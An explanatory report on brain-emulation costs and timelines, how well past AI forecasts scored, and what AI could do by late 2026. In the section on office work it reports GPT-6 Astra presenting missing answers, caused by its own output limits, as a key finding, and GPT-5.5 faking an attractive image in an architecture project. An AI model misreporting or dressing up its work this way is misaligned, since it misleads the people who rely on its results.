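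Other groups have used much simpler neurons to reach human scale. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues estimated in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) that JUPITER, a German supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. Futurism reported this estimate as a demonstration that such a network could run on JUPITER.

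The largest network that Golosio and colleagues actually ran used 1,024 graphics processors on another machine. It had about 230 million neurons, or 225,000 per processor, and its connections were random. The estimate for JUPITER was nearly 90 times as many neurons. The researchers also ran a more realistic model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex, but they checked its activity against an earlier version of their software, not against data from a monkey. This tested the program and provides little evidence of how closely the model resembles a brain.

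The largest brain simulation so far ran on LineShine, a supercomputer in China. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They used brain scans to divide the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and to estimate how many neurons each block contains and how strongly the blocks connect. They chose the individual synapses at random, within the limits set by these estimates, and drew their strengths and delays from bell curves.

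There are about 400 million possible pairs among 20,000 blocks. Even if the scans gave a separate, accurate value for every pair, they would provide only one measurement for every 250,000 synapses. A person's memories and skills depend on differences between individual synapses, which these scans cannot detect.

Because the wiring is random, the program can recreate a neuron's synapses from a formula when they are needed, instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method wouldn't work for a measured brain, because no short formula could reproduce wiring shaped by a lifetime of experience.

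Feng and colleagues showed the activity of 5,638 neurons in a normal version of the model and in one meant to represent epilepsy. Firing was steadier in the normal version. They reported no behaviour and acknowledged a mismatch between the output of simulations like theirs and real brain-scan signals.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | What researchers measured | What they assumed | Behaviour reproduced |
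|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain, 2024 | 127,400 | Over 50 million | Individual connections | Simple neurons, one synapse strength | Parts of feeding and grooming, without a body |
| Blue Brain rat cortex, 2024 | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | Cell types, shapes and densities | Individual connections | None |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | Cell types, links between regions | Individual connections | None |
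| Human brain at Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Scans of one man's brain | Individual connections, simple neurons | None |
| Human brain on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Brain scans | Individual connections, simple neurons | None |

The smallest model in the table is the only one with measured connections, and the only one that predicted how an animal would behave. A fly's reflexes are far simpler than the abilities a human brain is known for, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But the table doesn't support the idea that behaviour appears once a simulation is large enough.

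### The assumption that failed

Exascale computers, which can perform a billion billion calculations per second, arrived about when Markram expected. JUPITER, which IEEE Spectrum describes as Europe's first, was nearly fully operational in 2025.

Simulations became larger and faster as hardware improved. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier run on Japan's K computer took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 1.86 billion neurons. The Fudan simulation had 46 times as many neurons and took about 120 seconds to simulate one second.

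Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain in real time would take about ten times the speed of an exascale machine, along with one to three million gigabytes of memory. But the main difficulty is moving data between processors, not doing the arithmetic. The LineShine simulation ran at 24.4 petaflops, about 1% of the roughly 2,200 petaflops its processors could reach at their combined peak. A slow simulation could still be scientifically valuable if its wiring were right.

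The biological data were still missing. The large simulations of 2024 to 2026 still used statistical wiring, and none produced behaviour. Feng and colleagues also left out learning, because biologists do not know enough about how synapses change across the whole brain to set its parameters. A faster computer would not have solved that problem. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short overview by the team behind the 2025 review of the same title, likewise names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

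### The cost of a wiring map

If researchers can't derive the wiring from rules, they have to measure it, and until recently that was too expensive to do for a mammal. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and have many more branches, so proofreading one can take 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, which would come to $86 trillion for a human brain.

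The authors of the 2025 review use $1 billion as the budget at which a mouse connectome becomes realistic, and $100 billion for a human one. Dividing by the number of neurons gives the price each would require:

mouse: $1 billion / 70 million ≈ $14 per neuron

human: $100 billion / 86 billion ≈ $1.16 per neuron.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that mapping a complete mouse connectome could take 17 years. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion, more than 95% of the total. The proofreading estimate comes to $100 to $300 per neuron, well below Schons's figure, so it may have been too low for the methods of the time.

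The Human Brain Project's €607 million could not have paid for a mouse connectome at these prices, let alone a human one. Markram was therefore right that he could not afford to measure everything, and he could have met the date he predicted only by inferring the wiring.

AI has since changed the calculation. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER judges whether the result has the shape of a real neuron and rejects implausible joins. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Applied to the Wellcome estimate, that would lower the proofreading bill to

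$7 billion / 80 ≈ $90 million, up to $21 billion / 80 ≈ $260 million.

Including imaging, the total would be roughly $290 million to $560 million, below the $1 billion threshold. Imaging would then make up at least half of the cost, so even perfect tracing software could at most halve the total.

Expansion microscopy may make imaging cheaper. Researchers swell the tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can show its synapses. The non-profit E11 Bio combines this with protein "barcodes" that give neurons different colours. In a test on mouse tissue, the barcodes made automatic tracing of neurons eight times more accurate than a single colour did. Schons thinks these methods and PATHFINDER together could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. But the barcode test covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is more than 40,000 times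 larger.

Nobody has yet tried to map a whole mouse brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme to develop the methods, aiming to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. One of its main projects appears to have lost its government funding in 2025, although the work continues.

A human connectome remains much further away. Schons estimates that the first one would cost about $100 billion, by multiplying the expected cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000. The images would fill at least a trillion gigabytes.

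### Current dates for a human emulation

Schons, who led the 2025 review, gives unusually specific dates, and says that the later ones depend on success with the earlier ones.

| Brain | Date | Cost | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | In three to eight years | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
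| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

With the full error included, the human date extends to the late 2090s. Schons calls these estimates optimistic and bases them on trends and conversations with dozens of experts. In May 2026 the Allen Institute also estimated three to eight years for the small animals and "a few decades" for a human. Its article was about the same review, which Arkhipov co-wrote, so it is not independent support.

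The projected date for simulating a human brain is close to the mid-century date in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Their forecast has held up better than Markram's so far, mainly because its date has not arrived.

Recording activity is the hardest part to schedule. The largest mouse recordings capture about one million neurons twice a second, or two million measurements a second. Recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would require 14 billion, which is 7,000 times as many. Recording capacity has grown about fivefold a decade since the 1980s, and at that pace the gap would take

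10 × log(7,000) / log(5) ≈ 55 years

to close. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate faster growth since 2008, about 100-fold in 17 years, which would reduce the wait to about 33 years. Even that is too late for a mouse emulation in the 2030s. The trend may also stop, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can't distinguish single cells much more than a millimetre below the surface.

Schons's dates for the mouse and the human therefore depend on researchers learning to infer neurons' behavior from their wiring and molecules. Researchers would work out the relationship in flies and fish, where they can measure nearly everything, and then apply it to larger brains. Schons describes this approach as speculative and underexplored. It resembles Markram's plan to learn rules from rodents and apply them to people, except that researchers would measure the wiring instead of inferring it,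 and they could test the method on a complete small brain before paying for a large one.

Faster progress in AI might bring the dates forward, as it did for proofreading. Schons expects AI to help with some steps but doubts that it will shorten the whole process as much, because people must still grow animals, prepare tissue and run microscopes, and chemistry limits the speed of some steps. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Money is also a constraint, because nobody has committed the billions that the later stages would need.

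Schons expects the first human brain emulation to be generic, without any individual's memories or personality, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains.

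## Scores on short-range AI forecasts

Nobody can score the 2040 date yet, but many shorter-range forecasts have come due. They include the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and later forecasts of AI's test scores one to three years ahead. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on how many tasks AI would master in the first few years, but they expected advanced mathematics to take decades longer than it did. In the later forecasts, people's short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-range views.

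### The 2016 milestones after six years

Levermore (2023) scored the 32 milestones six and a half years after the survey. Grace and colleagues had asked when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't tell what a laboratory could have done, so Levermore counted only tasks that someone had publicly achieved, and allowed a year between a task becoming feasible and being achieved. The scores therefore cover what the surveyed researchers expected to become feasible within five and a half years of the survey.

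Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence range of seven to 15. The researchers' median answers implied about nine. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which Levermore tested by lengthening or shortening every predicted wait.

| Predicted waits | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
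| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

Levermore concluded that the researchers were "in general pretty accurate". A simpler comparison makes the result look less impressive. Ten of 32 is 31%, and someone who had said 31% for every task would have scored

0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21,

the same as the researchers. That person would have needed to know the total in advance, but the researchers very nearly did. If they had spread their nine expected successes evenly and said 28% for everything, they would have scored 0.22. They were right about how many tasks AI would master, but their opinions about which ones barely improved the score.

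Levermore thought the method might be unfair to the researchers because it rounded their forecasts down. If the median answers gave a task a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten, Levermore scored it as 10% for the whole period in between. Drawing a straight line between the two points avoids this, but gives a slightly worse score of 0.22. One reason is that it raises the researchers' implied chance of AI beating the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds* from 50% to 80%, and Levermore judged that AI had not done so.

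Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, got a score of 0.31, and took this as a slight sign that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. But this was a single shuffle, and it scored worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. The researchers still beat that average, so they knew something about the order. Of the eight tasks to which they gave at least an even chance, four happened, compared with six of the other 24. But on the straight-line method, their forecasts averaged 63% for the first group and 17% for the second. They were overconfident about both groups, which cancelled the benefit of knowing something about the order.

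The median predicted wait was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. Many respondents probably chose a round number because they had no better estimate, which would explain why the forecasts did so poorly at distinguishing early tasks from late ones.

### The milestones after ten years

The survey closed in June 2016, so ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. The table gives the medians for the respondents who named years. Grace and colleagues also averaged curves over all respondents, which give similar waits for most tasks, including 34 years for the Putnam competition and 43 for top theorems.

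| Task | Median wait | Even chance by | Achieved by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 years | 2019 | Yes, about 2019 |
| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players | 5 years | 2021 | Not shown |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.5 years | 2021 | Probably not |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 7 years | 2023 | Probably, by about 2024 |
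| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 7 years | 2023 | Yes, 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 10 years | 2026 | Yes, by February 2023 |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech | 10 years | 2026 | Yes, by February 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 10 years | 2026 | In effect, 2026 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 years | 2046 | No |
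| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 35 years | 2051 | Yes, 2025 |
| Think up and prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 years | 2066 | Proofs yes, choice of theorems unclear |

The researchers' timing was good on several tasks. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 got the highest grade on the American advanced-placement exam in US history, which includes essays. Machine translation is harder to date because Grace and colleagues defined success as matching an amateur's work in most popular languages, and no single test measures that. Levermore judged that machines had not reached this standard by February 2023, but the language models released over the following year or so probably did.

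The running milestone seemed likely to be missed until just before its deadline. In April 2025 the fastest robot in a Beijing half-marathon took two hours and 40 minutes. A year later a robot built by the phone maker Honor ran the same event in about 50 minutes, compared with a human record of about 57. At its average pace, the robot would cover 5 km in 12 minutes, faster than any person has. It did not race the world's best runners over 5 km, so a strict judge could still mark the milestone as open.

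AI has still not done two of the tasks that the researchers expected soonest. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of *StarCraft II* players in 2019 but did not consistently beat the very best, and DeepMind then turned to other projects. Another year of work might have been enough, in which case the task was feasible by the survey's definition even though nobody did it. The laundry forecast is a clearer miss, since robots can fold clothes but have generally been slower than a shop worker in demonstrations. General-purpose models are improving at this kind of work. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* relays Anthropic's results from November 2026, in which its newest model controlled robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. Neither result shows the speed that the laundry milestone requires.

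The bestseller is absent, as the researchers expected. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, wrote in November 2026 that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing.

### The error on mathematics

The largest errors were in mathematics. The Putnam competition is an annual contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The median respondent in 2016 had given this a 10% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051.

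A year after DeepSeek's result, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

The Riemann proof goes far beyond the difficulty of an ordinary theorem in a top journal, but the 2016 milestone also required the machine to think of such theorems itself and to prove them routinely and autonomously. AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, which is certainly routine. But a human took part in the Riemann proof, and Bernhard Riemann posed the problem. AI could prove such theorems about 40 years earlier than the researchers forecast, but there is less evidence about how well it chooses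 what to prove.

The researchers seem to have ranked tasks partly by how hard people find them. Few people can do well in the Putnam competition and nearly everyone can fold a shirt, so they expected machines to fold shirts first. Hans Moravec had warned against this in 1988, when he noted that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Present training methods also favour mathematics over folding shirts or writing novels. A computer can check a formal proof within minutes or hours, so a company can reward a model for correct proofs and repeat this an enormous number of times. A robot has to practise on real shirts or in an imperfect simulation, and nobody has an automatic test for a good novel.

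The forecasting failures on the two mathematical milestones are related, because reasoning models produced both results and anyone who didn't foresee those models would have been wrong about both. Using straight-line interpolation, the 2016 medians gave the Putnam result about a 6% chance by November 2025 and top theorems a 10% chance by mid-2026. Both happening would be very unlikely if the two were independent.

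### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared superforecasters with subject experts who had no record in forecasting. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, 169 people from the two groups answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions, including four on AI tests.

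| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

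Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On that question, the experts' forecast has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' has 0.95, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts gave the event nearly four times the superforecasters' probability, but neither group would have planned for it. Better language models caused all four results, so the four questions, like the 2016 milestones, are not separate tests.

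The superforecasters were too optimistic about two climate technologies. They expected green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The experts were even more optimistic on both questions, so the more optimistic group was less accurate here, although it had been more accurate on the AI questions.

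Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than the trend formula.

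The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Extrapolation works less well when a trend changes, and forecasters add the most value if they can predict the change. AI trends changed between 2022 and 2025, and forecasters mostly failed to predict it.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust. It grouped participants by their accuracy on the scored questions and compared the groups' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters did not share a view of these risks. The comparison covered risks such as human extinction rather than dates for AGI, so it bears on the 2040 forecast only indirectly.

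### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasts for a single year did better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Many respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, so they might have been likely to overestimate one year's progress.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
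|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
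| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for two of the five tests were almost exact, and only the Cybench forecast was far off. This accuracy was partly due to good timing. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made after it were about 10% too high. Many forecasters answered after o3 had already reached more than half of the final score, so they did not foresee the whole twentyfold rise.

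Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, even though the respondents were among the most optimistic people in the world about AI. The survey gave them an old starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that this explains only part of the error. The more optimistic respondents assumed threefold growth, which would have given $19.2 billion from the true starting point of about $6.4 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

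Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five tests, an average of 81% of the ranges contained it. On revenue, only 58% did. The revenue ranges were too narrow, perhaps because revenue had a shorter public record to learn from than test scores did.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder forecasts about the tests than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Epoch AI points out that two people can also agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, if only one of them thinks the scores measure progress towards it.

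### METR's time horizons

A percentage score on a test stops being useful once models approach 100%. METR therefore measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks the model can complete. This measure has no upper limit, so forecasters often extrapolate from it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the measurement works. METR collects more than a hundred self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, each with a result that a computer can check. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. A curve of this type is

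chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the length at which the chance is 50%. To find the 80% horizon, one looks for the shorter length at which the same curve passes 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, which a model usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

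From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. As the Forecasting Research Institute reported, the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is

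log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings

in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. The panel had, in effect, continued the old trend.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Most of the growth that the panel expected over eight months had happened in eighteen days. Several stronger models have appeared since, so the forecast was very probably too low.

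The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings. The experts expected that much progress in eight months of 2026, but then expected the same amount again to take at least three years. They may have expected a slowdown, or they may have followed the data for the near date and relied on a vague sense of "several years" for the later one, as people often do. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which is more consistent with their own forecast for 2026.

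The post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes an experienced forecaster's prediction of the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. The trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and the forecaster raised this to 24 hours because progress might be speeding up. METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after the model before it, and the forecaster concluded that even 24 hours was too low.

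### How well the horizon measures progress

The time horizons are uncertain, especially the longer ones. METR warned when it added Claude Mythos that its tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours. In January 2026, it had measured how long humans took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to include the uncertainty in human completion times. A plausible systematic error in those times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, the error would shift a forecast by only about eight months.

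Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a more serious problem for extrapolation. Fithian compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly increased across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was nearly as easy for an AI system as a three-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models whose horizons were rising through this range would have seemed to improve faster than they did.

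METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, compares them with tasks that researchers at AI companies actually give to AI agents. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. General capability scores imply a horizon of nearly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

Part of this gap comes from requiring 80% reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two groups of tasks gives rough time horizons for real work.

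| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks but still failed at many short ones, perhaps because some requests are vague or depend on things that only a colleague would know. On METR's own tasks, by contrast, the two horizons have grown at similar rates. These estimates come from two points per month at one company, and the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond the data, but they agree with Naam's finding that the 80% horizon on real work has grown slowly.

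METR's newest evaluation tries to include less tidy work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The best models had nevertheless moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish, which leaves forecasters with little to extrapolate.

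### From next year's score to a date decades away

A good short-range record shows that a forecaster follows the evidence, understands probabilities and can resist wishful thinking, which should help at any range. A bad record can also discredit a particular argument. Someone who predicted in 2016 that human-level AI would arrive in the 2050s, because they thought AI could not do mathematical research until then, no longer has that reason and should now choose an earlier date.

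The surveys' definition of human-level AI from 2016 requires AI to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest one, while short-range scores mostly reflect typical tasks. The Riemann proof brings the date much closer if mathematics is the last obstacle. It changes little if the last obstacle is skilled work with the hands, in which case the laundry forecast, which was too early, matters more. The 2016 researchers could have been right about all 28 milestones they expected within ten years and still have been decades wrong about the last task.

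Forecasters also have to choose which trend to continue. The table extends several of the trends above to a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work, which a forecaster might consider close to human level. For METR's original plot, it includes both METR's own doubling time of seven months and the four months given by Newsroom America.

| Trend | Starting point | Doubling time | 2,000 hours reached |
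|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 80% success | 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 4 months | 2029 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success | 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 7 months | 2031 |
| OpenAI's work, 50% success | 2.2 hours, October 2026 | 5 months | 2030 |
| OpenAI's work, 80% success | 16 minutes, October 2026 | 19 months | 2047 |

None of these is a serious forecast, and the last depends on a very small change over seven months, but they show where the large disagreements come from. Mistaking a four-month doubling time for a seven-month one is a big error in a one-year forecast, but it moves the final date by little more than two years. Requiring reliable success on ordinary work instead of tidy tasks moves the date by 16 years or more. A forecaster's record on next year's test scores can reveal an error in the doubling time, but it is almost no evidence of which standard is right.

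Forecasts over five to ten years would be more informative, because the different standards should lead to visibly different results by then. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 / 0.91).

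## What AI systems could do in 2026, measured against the definitions of the 2010s

As of December 2026, no AI system met either of the surveys' definitions of human-level AI. The best systems did some office and research tasks better than most people could, but people still had to choose and check much of that work. The systems could do little of the physical work that many occupations involve. They partly met the 2012–13 definition, which requires AI to carry out most professions as well as a typical human. They were far from meeting the 2016 definition, which requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help.

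### Office and professional work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do paid freelance projects from start to finish. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, introduced it in October 2025. It contains 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each. A project counts as automated if human judges rate the AI's work at least as highly as the professional's.

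The best agent of October 2025 automated 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% and the next-best model 8.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also ran inside better software, so the sixfold rise was not due to the models alone. Anthropic has released stronger models since July, so the best score available in December was probably higher.

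The Center for AI Safety also tried using AI judges in place of people. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the AI judge's score for GPT-5.5 was almost three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had faked an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was flawed. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in design software, which AI agents are bad at using.

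In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the output by hand, and each score was the share of its requirements for human work that the output met. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

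Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the staff standard, as reported by Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A model can average 82% without finishing a single task. Suppose that a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. Its chance of meeting all ten is

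0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14.

At 65% per requirement, the chance of finishing the task is about 0.01. Going from 65% to 82% would make a finished task ten times as likely, although most attempts would still fail. Real requirements aren't independent, because a model that understands a task tends to meet several at once. But the example shows why average scores can rise for a long time before a company can use the work unchecked, and why the amount of usable work may then increase quickly.

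Some of the October failures were errors of judgement. In an experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. In November, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

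Epoch AI doesn't sell any of these models, so it had less reason than their developers to overstate the results. But its trial was small and covered one research organisation, whose specialist staff may set a higher standard than the "typical human" of the 2012–13 definition.

In Epoch AI's survey *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a fifth of workers said AI now did all or most of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, reported by 7.1% of respondents. The 2012–13 definition is about whole professions, however, and AI can take over such tasks without being able to do anyone's whole job.

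### Research at AI companies

OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026. Their success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

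The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't mean that agents could do 46% of OpenAI's research. OpenAI warned that part of the rise from 23% in March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The rise overstates the agents' improvement if researchers have learned to hand over only suitable tasks, and understates it if they have begun delegating more ambitious ones. A human colleague would also sometimes need help with the same requests, so 100% is not the right standard.

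People still decided what to study. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

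OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said their idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

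In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figure, because it is a share of the company's work rather than a success rate on delegated tasks. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The AI judge in the freelance test was far too generous about quality, but a model that rates who led a project may make different mistakes. If the models rated both months in the same way, the increase is better evidence than the exact level.

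RAND's Sarma and colleagues proposed two events that should make people who expect AGI to be distant revise their assumptions: AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

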